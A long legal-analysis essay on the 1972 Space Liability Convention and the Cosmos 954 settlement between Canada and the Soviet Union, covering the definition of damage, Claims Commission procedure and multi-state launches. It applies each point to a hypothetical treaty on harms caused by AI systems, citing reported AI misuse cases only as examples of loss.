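Canada's Statement of Claim had reserved the right to ask for more money if further damage came to light, and much of the reactor core was still missing. Canada gave up that right when it agreed that the protocol settled "all matters", so it could not have claimed more from Moscow if the debris was later found to have made people ill. The risk was small if the experts were right about the remaining particles.

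### Did the Convention produce the payment?

Many writers treat the settlement as proof that the Convention works. McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* calls the case one of the "most compelling illustrations" of international law keeping order in space, especially because it happened during the Cold War. UPI said in 1981 that the Convention required the Soviet Union to pay for the clean-up.

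Pietkiewicz takes the opposite view. He points out that the protocol gives no legal basis and that the two states never set up a Claims Commission, and he concludes that diplomacy settled the matter. He even calls the Convention's provisions "dead". His position is not entirely consistent, because the same article describes the Convention as a reliable foundation for settling the dispute.

The absence of a claims commission is weak evidence for his view. The Convention provides for one only if talks fail, so a diplomatic settlement is what we would expect if the Convention were working normally. The protocol's omission of any reference to the Convention is better evidence. If the Soviet Union had been willing to pay because of the Convention, it would have had little reason to resist mentioning it, and Canada, which had based its claim on the Convention, had good reason to want it mentioned.

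The evidence for the Convention's influence comes mostly from the Canadian side. Canada framed its claim under Article II and, if the Yearbook article is right, used Article XII to choose which costs to include. The timing is also some evidence. The talks began in February 1980, just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Canada joined the boycott of the Moscow Olympics that summer. This was a bad time for a goodwill payment to a NATO member, so Canada's continuing legal claim is a more natural explanation for the Soviet payment.

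The Soviet Union did have a practical reason to settle, however. It had suspended its nuclear radar satellites after the crash and resumed launching them in April 1980, between the first and second rounds of talks. Meanwhile, at the United Nations, Canada was pressing for restrictions on reactors in orbit. Moscow may have wanted to end the dispute, but this is only an inference from the dates. Neither Pietkiewicz nor Schwartz and Berlin cite a Soviet explanation for the payment.

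More direct evidence about the amount favours the diplomatic reading. The Yearbook article rejects the idea that the low figure shows the Convention is inadequate. It lists other considerations behind the settlement: earlier lump-sum settlements, whether to prolong the talks, and politics. When the two sides initialled the tentative agreement, a Canadian spokesman told reporters, "This is the best deal we could get." A round number close to half the claim looks like a compromise between two governments rather than a calculation under Article XII.

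My best guess is that the Convention influenced the Soviet decision to pay a good deal, and the amount much less. I'm not very confident about the first part, because Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty would have given Canada a claim even without the Convention, and the American payment to Japan shows that a superpower will sometimes pay when no treaty requires it.

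## Canada's clean-up bill: which losses count as damage

Canada and the Soviet Union settled without deciding whether the Convention covers the cost of a clean-up. Canadian officials later wrote that the two sides had settled on a lump sum "without the need for agreement" on such questions. Terekhov, a Russian lawyer in the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, quotes the remark in *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects with Nuclear Power Sources* (1992) as evidence that the Convention was not the basis of the payment.

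Absolute liability leaves a launching state with almost no defence once the claimant has shown damage, so its best remaining argument is often that the loss doesn't count as damage.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article I(a) defines damage as death, injury, "other impairment of health", or loss of or harm to property. The definition uses the word "means" rather than "includes", and Schwartz and Berlin conclude that the list is complete. The Convention therefore provides no compensation for a loss outside the list, even if the loss is real.

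Loss of life and personal injury are the easiest losses to classify as damage. Terekhov points out that it makes no difference whether a piece of metal hits someone or radiation from a fallen reactor makes them ill.

"Other impairment of health" is less clear. Stephen Gorove, an American space lawyer, read it in light of the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. Taken literally, his reading would count almost any distress as damage. Ronald Alexander argued that "personal injury" already covers physical harm, so the extra words must refer to mental harm. But they could instead refer to illnesses such as radiation sickness, which people don't usually call injuries. A 1972 staff report for the US Senate excluded psychic injury "caused without physical contact". Mental illness that follows a physical injury is therefore probably covered,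 while mental harm alone is in dispute.

During the search, the people of Baker Lake asked an officer what radiation would do to the caribou, the fish and them. Canada based its claim on property, but Schwartz and Berlin think it could have called this anxiety an impairment of health under the Convention and the search a way of relieving it. They admit that hardly anyone had studied how the crash affected northerners.

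Under the Convention, damaged property may belong to a state, a person or a company. Cosmos 954 broke nothing that anyone owned, so Canada had to show that land can be damaged even when nothing on it is broken.

### Contaminated land as damaged property

Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory "unfit for use". Schwartz and Berlin support this argument with a theory that property is damaged when it becomes less suitable for the purposes for which its owners value it. Under this theory, a physical change is neither necessary nor sufficient for damage. Rain from another country's weather experiment would irrigate a rice field but might flood a building site. A satellite that flattens a house due for demolition may cause no damage in this sense.

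This explains why a patch of radioactive ground counts as damage, but not why the Soviet Union should pay for searching a huge area that was mostly clean. To justify that, Schwartz and Berlin imagine an army that strays across a border while practising with land mines and can't remember where it laid them. They argue that the neighbour should recover the cost of sweeping the whole area, even if it finds few mines or none, because nobody could safely use the land until someone had checked it. They compare this with Mississauga, Ontario, which was evacuated in 1979 after a train carrying chlorine crashed. Most of the gas had gone harmlessly into the upper atmosphere, but people couldn't live in the city until they knew that.

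Under this argument, damage depends partly on what the owner knows, so without a limit a government could establish damage simply by being afraid. Schwartz and Berlin require a sound reason to believe the danger is real. Canada had one because it knew a reactor had come down, and its searchers were finding fragments that could kill.

Canada next argued that it had a duty to limit the harm. Its Statement of Claim, which JAXA reproduces, based this duty on general international law, Canadian law, and Article VI of the Convention, which Canada said required a claimant to take reasonable care. That overstates Article VI, which reduces compensation only when the claimant side was grossly negligent or meant to cause damage.

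Schwartz and Berlin also criticize Canada for writing of reducing "the harmful consequences of the damage", which might suggest that the damage was the arrival of the debris and the contamination only its consequence. The Convention does not compensate for arrival alone, so it would have been safer to say that the contamination was the damage and that the search reduced it.

The duty to limit harm also let Canada put a figure on its loss. No one could say how much value the tundra had lost, but Canada could add up what it had spent on the search. On Schwartz and Berlin's account, the Soviet Union could object only by showing that cleaning up cost unreasonably more than leaving the debris where it fell. That objection was stronger than they allow, because few people lived on the land and the Soviet government had already said it would have called off such a search at home. Canada would have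 answered that some fragments were lethal and that it could not responsibly leave them for a hunter to find.

Finally, Canada relied on Article XII's standard of full restoration. It argued that the search had restored the land "to the extent possible", so the search costs were costs of restoration.

### Extra costs and regular wages

Canada's strict reading of Article XII also explains why it claimed only its extra costs. It left out its soldiers' regular wages, which it would have paid even without a crash.

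Canada arguably lost the work the soldiers would otherwise have done, and nothing in Article XII plainly forbids a claim for their wages. But the exercises and patrols that a search displaces are hard to price, and Canada had limited its claim to costs that were reasonable, closely caused by the crash and calculable with reasonable certainty. Its decision not to claim the wages is therefore better evidence of caution than of what the law requires.

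This rule is awkward to copy because it favours unprepared governments. A state that hires contractors after an accident can claim their whole fee, while a state that keeps its own trained team can claim little more than overtime and fuel. Schwartz and Berlin accept this for standing teams. They would not expect a state to recover the annual cost of keeping a team ready for falling satellites, partly because nobody could divide that cost fairly among all the launching states.

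### The objections

Peter Haanappel raised the main objection in the Journal of Space Law (1978), within months of the crash. He thought the debris had done no measurable damage to the Canadian environment and that Canada had spent its money on preventing possible later harm. In his view, the Convention's definition of damage could not, "by any stretch of the imagination", cover that spending.

Schwartz and Berlin answer that the contamination was damage already done, and that international law has never denied compensation just because a loss was hard to measure. They add that Canada should recover its costs even if the search was purely preventive. They compare a man who rebuilds his house after it burns down, a man who puts out a fire in his kitchen, and a man who digs a trench that stops a fire before it reaches his house. They argue that it would be perverse to compensate the first two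 but not the third, because the law is meant to encourage prevention.

This argument is persuasive as policy but has less support in the Convention's text. Article II makes a state pay for damage that its space object has caused, and in the case of the trench, no damage has occurred. Schwartz and Berlin call Haanappel's reading "excessively literalistic", yet they read the same definition literally when they reject Canada's claim for trespass. The two positions are compatible if the cost of preventing a listed loss counts as part of that loss, since an insult to sovereignty is not listed in any form. States drafting a new treaty would do better to state this rule explicitly.

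Schwartz and Berlin's criticism of the trespass claim is stronger under the Convention than under general international law, because the Convention's definition of damage does not mention an affront to a state's dignity. The Soviet delegate said during drafting that the Convention should not allow nominal damages (token sums for wrongs that caused no loss), and the US Senate staff report took the same view. Schwartz and Berlin use the same ground to reject Canada's complaint that the debris interfered with its right to decide what happens on its territory. They think this complaint might have succeeded under general international law if there was serious reason to believe the debris was harmful.

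Terekhov lists about a dozen writers who disagree over whether the Convention covered the crash. Much of the disagreement is over whether the soil of the Northwest Territories counts as property, in which case Canada's argument works, or as environment, which the Convention's definition of damage does not mention. Terekhov thinks it is justified to treat land that belongs to someone as property, but denies that the Cosmos 954 settlement is a precedent for this.

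### The 1992 nuclear power principles

Less than a month after the crash, Canada asked the UN's space committee to consider what had happened. This eventually led to the UN General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1992), eleven non-binding principles on satellites that get their electricity from nuclear power. Several directly address Canada's complaints. Under Principle 5, for example, a launching state should warn other states as soon as it knows of a malfunction that could bring radioactive material down.

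Principle 9 deals with compensation. Its first paragraph confirms that the Convention applies to nuclear-powered objects, and its second repeats the standard of full restoration from Article XII. The third adds that, "for the purposes of this principle", compensation includes "duly substantiated expenses for search, recovery and clean-up operations". Compensation also includes the cost of help from third parties, so a state in Canada's position could now ask for what the Americans spent.

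Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from this paragraph. Pedrazzi thinks it removed any doubt that the Convention covers such expenses, and that its importance for interpreting the Convention "cannot be overstated". Terekhov thinks it proves that the Convention does not cover them, because otherwise the paragraph would have been unnecessary. Terekhov's best evidence is that a 1983 Canadian draft said the launching state should pay clean-up expenses "in accordance with" the Convention, but the final text does not.

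Pedrazzi's reading fits the text better. The second paragraph of Principle 9 adds nothing to Article XII, as Terekhov concedes, so the drafters were willing to restate existing law. That paragraph also refers to compensation payable under the Convention, and "compensation" most naturally means the same thing in the next sentence. Canada had just recovered half of what it asked for, so it had good reason to want the point in writing whatever it thought the Convention meant.

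Even so, a General Assembly resolution can't amend a treaty, and this one concerns only nuclear-powered objects. If a state searches its territory and finds that nothing was damaged, the principles recommend that the launching state reimburse it, but Terekhov reads the Convention as not applying, which would leave the searching state without a binding claim.

### Losses the definition leaves open

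The United States said during the negotiations that the Convention covered damage "traceable directly" to a launch, flight or re-entry, but not remote losses with only a hypothetical connection to one. SSI gives the example of an employer who has to replace an injured worker. The worker has a claim, but on the American view the employer does not. Pedrazzi agrees that the causal link must be sufficiently direct, though the Convention does not say how direct.

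The 1972 Senate staff report listed lost earnings, lost profits, loss of the use of property and interest as doubtful claims. The US State Department thought such claims were possible because Article XII refers to international law and "the principles of justice and equity". One way to reconcile this with the short list in Article I is to use Article I to determine whether there is damage and Article XII to determine how much the damage is worth. On this reading, the owner of a shop wrecked by a rocket stage could claim for the weeks without trade as well as for the building, but the owner of an undamaged shop next door could not claim for trade lost because customers stayed away.

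The Convention's definition of damage probably excludes harm to an environment that nobody owns. He Qizhi, one of the writers in Terekhov's survey, would include the environment only where it is part of the Earth's surface under a state's jurisdiction, which leaves out the high seas. A coastal state might still recover some costs. Schwartz and Berlin think that if the reactor had fallen in international waters, Canada could have charged the Soviet Union for keeping the debris off Canadian shores, though nobody could have charged it for the damage to the sea.

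The last open question is whether damage without physical impact counts. Article I lists the kinds of loss that qualify as damage but doesn't say how they must be caused, though the delegates were thinking of falling objects. The Senate staff report excluded electrical interference, such as one satellite jamming another's signals. *The Notion of “Damage” Caused by a Space Object*, written forty years after the Convention, asks what should happen when broadcasting or Earth-observation satellites harm people's privacy or personality. Those harms are the closest parallel in space law to the harm caused by an AI-fabricated photograph.

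### AI losses under the same definition

Suppose states copied Article I into an AI treaty, replacing "space object" with "AI system". Since an AI model does not physically strike anything, they would first have to agree that damage does not require physical impact. The conclusions below assume they agreed, and do not consider who launched an attack or which state would have to pay.

Deaths from a failed hospital or power system would count, because loss of life comes first in the Convention's definition of damage. The dispute would be about causation. If an AI-run attack cuts the power and a patient on a ventilator dies that night, the link is fairly direct, but if the hospital postpones operations and a patient dies of cancer a year later, it may be impossible to show that the delay caused the death. The blackout itself would not be damage. In UNOOSA's text of the Convention, Article XXI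 mentions interference with "the functioning of vital centres", but only as a reason for states to consider sending help.

Physical damage from a cyberattack would also count. A generator broken by false commands is damaged property by any test. Equipment that is intact but will no longer start is damaged under Schwartz and Berlin's test, because its owner can't use it.

Corrupted data is a closer case. Legal systems differ on whether data is property, but a claimant could avoid the question by claiming for damage to the computer. A hospital server full of scrambled records is less fit for its purpose, much like land that nobody can walk on, and the cost of restoring the records is the cost of repair. This argument would probably succeed if the records can be restored. If they cannot, the claimant would have to put a value on the data itself and show that it was property.

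Stolen data would generally not count as damage. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that attackers it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations around the world. They got into a small number of them and extracted private data. The victims still had their data afterwards and could still use it, but they had lost its secrecy, which the definition does not mention. They would have a better claim for the cost of checking their systems, because an organisation that knows an intruder has been inside, but not what the intruder left behind, is in the same position as the country with the lost land mines.

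Emergency response costs would be treated as they were in Canada's bill. A government could claim for outside specialists and overtime if they were repairing damage or stopping it from spreading, but probably not for the salaries of its own cybersecurity staff. If the responders stopped the attack before it damaged anything, the claim would depend on whether one agrees with Haanappel or with Schwartz and Berlin. Neither view would support a claim for strengthening networks because a dangerous new model has come out, since that expense is closer to the cost of a standing team that waits for satellites.

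Market losses would not count. If a fabricated news report lowers share prices, investors are poorer, but nobody is hurt and their property is intact, since they still hold the same shares. A factory's lost sales might count if an attack wrecked its machines, because the lost sales would be part of the value of the damage. The factory's suppliers and shareholders would be in the same position as the injured worker's employer.

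Fabricated sexual images would mostly fall outside the definition. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a model made by the American company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, mainly women, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in response. A woman in Jakarta who became clinically depressed could argue that her health was impaired under Gorove's reading, but not under the Senate staff report's. A woman who was humiliated but not ill would have no claim, and neither would one who lost her job over the picture, unless the loss followed from an illness. This result seems the hardest to defend, because the images do serious and easily foreseeable harm.

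### What an AI treaty would have to add

Some of these gaps are easy to close. A treaty could say that damage includes "the loss or corruption of data, and the reasonable cost of restoring it". Restoration work is invoiced, so a host state could estimate fairly well how much it might owe. States would argue at length over value only when nobody could restore the data.

Adding "the disclosure of confidential data" would create far more uncertainty. A stolen customer list has no agreed price, and the loss depends on what the thief does with it, perhaps years later. Governments also steal one another's secrets and would be reluctant to agree to pay for doing so. A narrower clause could cover the cost of notifying the people affected and replacing their passwords, but not the value of the data itself.

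For response costs, states could borrow from Principle 9(3) and cover "duly substantiated expenses for investigation, containment and restoration". They should add "whether or not other damage occurs", to close the gap that Terekhov found. But the victim would then decide how much to spend, and the host state would pay. In Terekhov's example, a launching state predicts that a reactor will fall on one country, and a neighbouring country also searches and finds nothing. Terekhov would reimburse the neighbour if it had valid reasons to doubt the prediction. After an attack by an AI system, dozens of countries might have valid reasons to check their networks. Limiting the clause to extra costs and to a specific, imminent threat would limit the bill, though people would still disagree about what was imminent.

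An AI treaty would need a clearer phrase for mental harm than "other impairment of health". One model is a draft treaty that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, considered in 2008 for damage that aircraft cause to people on the ground. It covered mental injury only if this was a "recognisable psychiatric illness" resulting from bodily injury or from direct exposure to likely death or injury. An AI treaty could still require a recognised illness, which doctors can assess, but drop the requirement of physical injury or danger, which victims of fabricated images would not meet. Each claim would then need medical evidence that the image caused the illness.

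To cover humiliation, a treaty would have to name the harm, for example as "the creation or distribution of sexual images of an identifiable person without consent". Judges could not calculate this loss the way they calculate repair costs. A fixed sum for each victim would make each award predictable, but it would abandon Article XII's principle that compensation matches the actual loss. The total would still depend on how many people the images showed.

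The same ICAO draft left environmental damage to the law of the country where it happened. This avoids an argument among the negotiators, but the same spill would then cost a different amount on each side of a border. The rule also doesn't cover the high seas, because they belong to no country.

Market losses would be the most expensive addition. A clause covering "economic loss" without any physical damage would have no natural limit, since one failed payment system can cost money to everyone who trades with its customers, and then to those traders' own trading partners. Requiring a "direct consequence", as the ICAO draft did, helps only if states agree on what is direct. They could instead list the services whose interruption counts, such as electricity, hospitals and payments, and pay only the people who were cut off. A host state would probably also insist on a ceiling on liability. ICAO's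 draft had one for each aircraft and event, and excluded punitive damages. The states that negotiated the Convention refused a ceiling, but the Convention covered a much shorter list of losses.

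## How a claim passes between governments, and the Claims Commission that has never sat

Only a state can claim under the Convention, and only against another state, so a citizen or company that suffers damage needs a government to take up its claim. Lawyers call this espousal. Articles VIII to XX set out how a government presents a claim and what it can do if the other side won't settle.

### Who may claim

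Article VIII lists the states that may claim, in order:

1. the state that suffered the damage, or whose citizen or company suffered it;
2. if the state of nationality has not claimed, the state where the damage happened;
3. if neither has claimed or announced that it will, the state where the victim permanently lives.

Suppose falling debris injures a Kenyan engineer who lives in Germany and is on holiday in Brazil. Kenya may claim for her. If it does not, Brazil may, and if neither does, Germany may. Outside the Convention, international law would normally allow only Kenya to claim. But most people are hurt in the country where they live and hold citizenship, so no other state could claim for them. Pedrazzi expects the rule to have little practical effect.

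The engineer cannot make any of these governments act. Kerrest (2001), in *Dispute resolution mechanism for damage caused by space objects*, argues that the usual principles of diplomatic protection apply, so a government may refuse to bring a claim for any reason and without explanation. He adds that governments often refuse for political reasons, and that the relative power of the two states matters. If the government does bring a claim and wins, international law treats the money as compensation for the state's own loss, so the victim has no guarantee of receiving all of it.

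In the Cosmos 954 claim, the only one made under the Convention, Canada sought to recover its own costs. The claim therefore provides very little evidence of how a private victim would fare.

### The one-year limit and the choice of courts

The claimant state sends its claim to the launching state through diplomatic channels. If the two have no diplomatic relations, the claimant can ask another state to present the claim, or can submit it through the UN Secretary-General if the claimant and the launching state are both UN members.

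Article X gives a government one year to present a claim, counted from the date of the damage or the identification of the launching state. If the government did not know about the damage, or could not tell whose object caused it, the year starts when it found out or when it could reasonably have been expected to, whichever is earlier. The limit applies even if the full extent of the damage is not yet known, but the claimant may revise its figures until a year after it becomes known. Article X has no final cut-off date, so a government that discovers hidden damage after twenty years could still claim if it had not been careless.

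Under ordinary international law, victims usually have to seek a remedy in the courts of the state that harmed them before their own government can bring a claim for them. Article XI of the Convention removes this requirement. Victims may still sue in the launching state, but their government cannot present a Convention claim for the same damage while that case is under way.

On its own, Article XI would let a victim try the courts first and fall back on the state's liability under the treaty if the case failed. Kerrest thinks that this would be sensible but that Article X prevents it. Claims under the Convention must be made within a year, and a court will hardly ever decide such a case in that time. He looks for a way around this in the wording of Article XI but doubts that one exists, so victims have to choose between the courts and the treaty at the start.

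The text makes the choice less strict in two ways. Victims could sue and then drop the case before the one-year deadline for their government's claim. They could also sue in their own country, because Article XI mentions only the courts of a launching state and claims under other international agreements.

### How a commission is formed

If a year of talks produces no settlement, either government can require a Claims Commission. The year runs from the day the claimant notifies the launching state that it has submitted the documents for its claim. Once either government requests a commission, each side has two months to appoint one member, and the two sides choose the chair together. If they have not agreed on a chair within four months of the request, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within a further two months.

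A launching state cannot block a commission by ignoring it. If it appoints nobody, the chair can decide the case alone at the claimant's request. The process can still stall if the Secretary-General does not appoint a chair, because the Convention has no further fallback.

The commission decides whether the launching state owes anything and how much, by majority vote if it has three members. It should finish within a year of being set up, though it can extend this deadline. It must give reasons and publish its award. The two governments share the costs equally unless the commission decides otherwise.

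The award is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must "consider in good faith". The Soviet Union consented to the treaty only on this condition. Pedrazzi classes the procedure as a reinforced form of conciliation that comes close to arbitration.

### The states that accept binding awards

The UN General Assembly's *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1971) records a last-minute proposal by Canada, made on 8 November 1971, to add a paragraph to Article XIX. It would have let any party declare that it accepted awards as binding in disputes with any other state that did the same. Three days later, the sponsors of the resolution approving the Convention put a similar sentence in the resolution instead, and Canada withdrew its proposal. Canada said it hoped many states would make the declaration.

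Few states have declared in advance that they will treat a Claims Commission's award as binding. Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, lists ten: Austria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. Nine of them accept binding awards only in relation to states that accept the same obligation. New Zealand's declaration has no such condition, so a state in dispute with New Zealand could presumably make an award binding by agreeing to it at the time.

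The resolution refers to making the declaration "on becoming a party", but states have not treated this as a deadline. Finland ratified the Convention in 1977 and made its declaration in October 2001, according to the UK government, one of the treaty's three depositaries. Neither the British nor the Dutch list shows a declaration by the United States, Russia, China, France, India or Japan.

Kerrest gives a commercial reason for this. Launching states compete for customers, and when several states take part in a launch, the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of them. If only one of those states had accepted binding awards, it would be the obvious one to pursue. He concludes that most of the main launching states would have to accept them together.

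### Canada's timetable

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979. On 15 March it sent a second note with the schedule of costs for the second phase of the search (*Canada*). Canada could have argued that its documentation was complete in January, since the claim already gave totals for both phases, but the Soviet Union could have argued that it was complete only in March. The table shows the timetable under both readings, assuming that Canada asked for a commission at the first opportunity and that every later step took as long as the Convention allows.

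| | Counting from 23 January 1979 | Counting from 15 March 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada can require a commission | 23 January 1980 | 15 March 1980 |
| Each side's deadline to appoint a member | 23 March 1980 | 15 May 1980 |
| Deadline to agree on a chair | 23 May 1980 | 15 July 1980 |
| Secretary-General's deadline to appoint a chair | 23 July 1980 | 15 September 1980 |
| Award due | 23 July 1981 | 15 September 1981 |

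The two governments agreed on settlement terms in November 1980 and signed on 2 April 1981, nearly four months before the earlier of the two award dates. With full Soviet cooperation, both sides could have appointed their members and agreed on a chair by 23 March 1980, which would have made the commission's award due ten days before the signing. But a government willing to cooperate that much would probably have settled anyway.

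An award would not have ended the matter either. Canada had agreed in 1975 to accept awards as binding, but only with states that did the same, and the Soviet Union had not. So Canada would have received a recommendation in mid-1981 and then had to negotiate over whether the Soviet Union would follow it.

The dates also suggest that the possibility of a commission may have mattered even though Canada never asked for one. The Convention gives the two sides a year to negotiate before either can require a commission. *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (Christol, 1980) reports that Canada had received no substantial response by September 1979. On 28 September a Soviet representative at the United Nations said that one could be expected, but it had still not arrived by 31 October. Talks began in February 1980, a few weeks after Canada gained the right to require a commission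 if the year is counted from January 1979, or shortly before if it is counted from March.

Canada had also shown that it was considering a commission. Its Statement of Claim, which JAXA reproduces, reserved the right to charge the Soviet Union for a commission's costs and for interest from the date of any award. Still, the match in dates could be a coincidence, since no Soviet document links the start of talks to the deadline and large bureaucracies are often slow to answer claims for money.

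### What each side gained by avoiding a ruling

The Soviet Union avoided a public, reasoned decision that its satellite had damaged Canada and that clean-up costs count as damage. Such a decision would have been expensive for a country that was still launching reactors into low orbit and still having them fail. Pietkiewicz reports that another reactor-powered satellite, Cosmos 1402, came down over the Atlantic in February 1983, less than two years after the settlement. A commission's ruling would not have bound anyone in that case, but any country with debris on its land would have quoted it.

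Canada avoided the risk of losing before a Claims Commission. If a commission had agreed with Haanappel that the Convention did not cover the clean-up, it could have recommended no compensation, and Canada would then have found it much harder to keep bargaining.

The settlement also looks reasonable when compared with the risk of going to a commission. Canada got C$3 million of the C$6.04 million it had asked for. Leaving aside delay and legal costs, and assuming a commission would have awarded everything or nothing, Canada should have preferred a commission only if it saw a better than 50% chance of both winning and being paid in full. If, for illustration, it had put its chance of winning at 70% and the chance that Moscow would then follow a non-binding award also at 70%, the combined chance would have been 49%, making the two options almost equal. A government with a good case could therefore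 sensibly accept half. A Canadian spokesman told UPI that talks over a settlement of this kind would be hard with any country.

This settlement left other countries worse off because it did not resolve whether the Convention covers clean-up costs. Two governments that settle privately have little reason to consider that effect on others.

### The same procedure for AI harm

If states copied these articles into an AI treaty, people harmed by a foreign model would depend on their own government to bring a claim, and many governments would have reasons not to. The host state might be an ally, a supplier of advanced chips, or the home of the cloud services that the victims' government uses. That government could easily put these interests ahead of a claim for a few hundred people.

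A government might also bring a claim but use it, or the money it receives, for something other than compensating the victims. In 1965 Japan and South Korea declared all claims between them settled, and Japan provided $300 million in grants along with loans. South Korea spent most of the money on economic development, and people whom Japan had forced to work during the war received little of it. An AI treaty could require governments to pass compensation on to the victims. Making governments bring claims in the first place would be harder, though a treaty could let victims or their representatives go to the commission directly.

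Governments would probably be most willing to claim for their own losses, as Canada did. For example, a ministry that had to rebuild its computer systems would have documented costs and a reason to recover them.

The one-year limit would also cause problems when harm is discovered late. The owner of Cosmos 954 and the minute it re-entered the atmosphere were both known. But suppose hospitals in one country use a foreign model that gives slightly wrong advice about drug doses, and patients die for three years before a researcher notices the pattern. Article X would not automatically rule out claims for the early deaths, because the year starts only when the government knew or should have known about the harm. The host state would argue, however, that a careful government would have checked hospital records sooner. A government with few technical staff would struggle to rebut this, especially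 if the developer held the logs that could have revealed the error.

A longer time limit would help, and so would pausing it while victims sue the developer. The pause would fix the problem that Kerrest found in the Convention. It should also appeal to host states, since they would have nothing to pay if the developer paid the victims through the courts.

The procedure may be worth copying even though a host state could reject an award. Kerrest thinks that the mere existence of a commission pushes governments to settle, and that a state publicly found liable would struggle to avoid paying. The Canadian case fits the first point, if the timing of the talks was not a coincidence. The second is untested because no commission has ever issued an award.

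Making awards binding would also help less than expected. The International Court of Justice's judgment in Nicaragua v. United States was binding and held that the United States owed reparations, but the United States never paid, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991. Binding status may make little difference when a powerful state is determined not to pay, though a published award with reasons and a figure could be enough to persuade an undecided state even if it isn't binding, particularly when that state's developers want to keep selling in the country that won. A small country that depends on those developers would have less bargaining power.

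A commission on AI harm would also need the power to demand evidence, which the Convention does not mention. Canada could prove its case with debris found on its own territory, but a state harmed by a model might need the developer's records to show that the model caused the damage. Without those records, a commission might have no basis for an award.

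## Launches with several liable states, and who would count as an AI host state

Canada had only one state to claim against for Cosmos 954, because the Soviet Union built the satellite, owned it and launched it from its own territory. Many commercial launches involve companies from several countries. A state is liable if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or the facility, so a single flight can have four launching states or, as Pedrazzi points out, more.

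### A Rocket Lab flight from New Zealand

On 5 August 2025 an Electron rocket took off from New Zealand carrying QPS-SAR-12, an Earth-imaging satellite owned by the Japanese company iQPS. Rocket Lab, which built and flew the rocket, is an American corporation with a New Zealand subsidiary and its own launch range on the Mahia Peninsula, according to *About us*, a page by MBIE, the New Zealand ministry that regulates space activity.

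The territory was New Zealand's, which makes New Zealand a launching state regardless of who owned the rocket and the satellite.

Identifying the state that launched the rocket is harder because a company launched it. Under the prevailing reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a company's launch counts as a launch by its state of nationality, so the United States is also a launching state.

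The launch range also belongs to a company. Schrogl and Davies, who were chairman and secretary of a UN working group on the launching-state definition, know of no simple rule for when a facility counts as a state's. In *A new look at the "launching State"* (2002), they ask whether a launch site would count if a state had paid for it, or had taken it over after the owner defaulted. The answer doesn't matter here because New Zealand and the United States already qualify as launching states on other grounds.

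The remaining state is Japan, whose company bought the launch. New Zealand's notice in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025) lists Japan as the only other launching state for the satellite, and the United States as the only other launching state for the two rocket stages.

The Convention gives this division little support. Its definition of a space object includes the launch vehicle, so a state that procures a satellite's launch is arguably a launching state for the rocket as well. One of the stages fell out of orbit on 5 September 2025. If it had wrecked a house in Chile, Chile could have claimed against New Zealand and the United States, and would have had a good argument against Japan. New Zealand's notice would not have settled whether Japan was liable, because New Zealand cannot decide on Chile's behalf which states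 owe Chile compensation.

### Does a private customer's state procure the launch?

The Convention's literal wording covers only "a State which" procures a launch, and iQPS is not a state. Kerrest (1997) takes a broader view in *Launching Spacecraft from the Sea and the Outer Space Treaty*, that when a private customer buys a launch, the customer's national state becomes a launching state.

New Zealand follows the broader view. Besides Japan for QPS-SAR-12, it named France for five satellites of the French company Kinéis in a 2024 notice of the same title, and Rwanda for a satellite owned by E-Space Africa Limited in another from February 2025. It applies the same view when the customer is from New Zealand. When the University of Auckland launched a satellite on an American rocket from California in June 2025, New Zealand reported the object and named the United States as the other launching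 state, counting itself as one too.

Differences between the treaty's English and Russian texts, which are equally authentic, add to the disagreement. Schrogl and Davies explain that the English "procure" suggests that a state paid for a launch or got some benefit from it, while the Russian word means "organises". A customer that books one of fifty places on a rocket has paid for a launch but has hardly organised it. The case against Japan is stronger, because QPS-SAR-12 was the only satellite on its flight.

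Either word is even harder to apply when a manufacturer sells a satellite "delivered in orbit". The manufacturer buys the launch and the operator takes over once the satellite is working, so the manufacturer's state, the operator's state or both might count.

A broad reading gives victims more states to claim from, but Schrogl and Davies warn that it also gives every state that might be liable a reason to impose its own licences and insurance requirements on the same flight. The customer's state may know the least about the rocket, since export controls can keep the technical details from it, so it may demand too much insurance.

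The Convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals, so if Japan counts as a launching state, a Japanese farmer hit by the debris probably loses the Convention's protection.

### Joint and several liability

Under Article V of the Convention, states that jointly launch an object are jointly and severally liable, and a state that provides only the territory or facility counts as a participant. If the damage in Chile came to $30 million, Chile could demand all of it from New Zealand, even if an American engineer had made the mistake that caused it. New Zealand could then seek repayment from the United States and perhaps Japan. Article V does not specify each state's share, whereas Article IV divides the cost by fault after a collision in orbit.

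Launching states can agree in advance on how to split liability, but their agreement does not bind the victim. In practice, according to Schrogl and Davies, China accepts liability only until its rocket has put a foreign satellite into the correct orbit. After that, the state with jurisdiction and control over the satellite must cover any claim. A victim could still collect from China, which would then have to recover the money from that state.

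Some governments thought joint and several liability was too hard on states that provide only their territory. The 2002 report of the United Nations Legal Subcommittee records their request for a "differentiated approach", but the working group left the rule unchanged and recommended agreements between the launching states. Such agreements protect a country like New Zealand only if its partners honour them, and a small country hosting launches for a much larger one may not be able to insist on good terms.

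### A Sea Launch flight from the Pacific

In October 2000, the company Sea Launch put the communications satellite Thuraya-1 into orbit for an operator in the United Arab Emirates. The company launched it from a converted oil platform on the Equator in the Pacific, outside any state's territory.

Kerrest had worked through the launching-state test for Sea Launch in 1997, before its first flight:

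| Participant | Role and share of the company | State | Kerrest's view of that state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's space subsidiary | Led the venture, sold the launches, provided the home port (40%) | United States | Launching state |
| RSC Energia | Supplied the third stage, directed the launch (25%) | Russia | Launching state |
| Kvaerner | Provided the platform and command ship (20%) | Norway | Uncertain |
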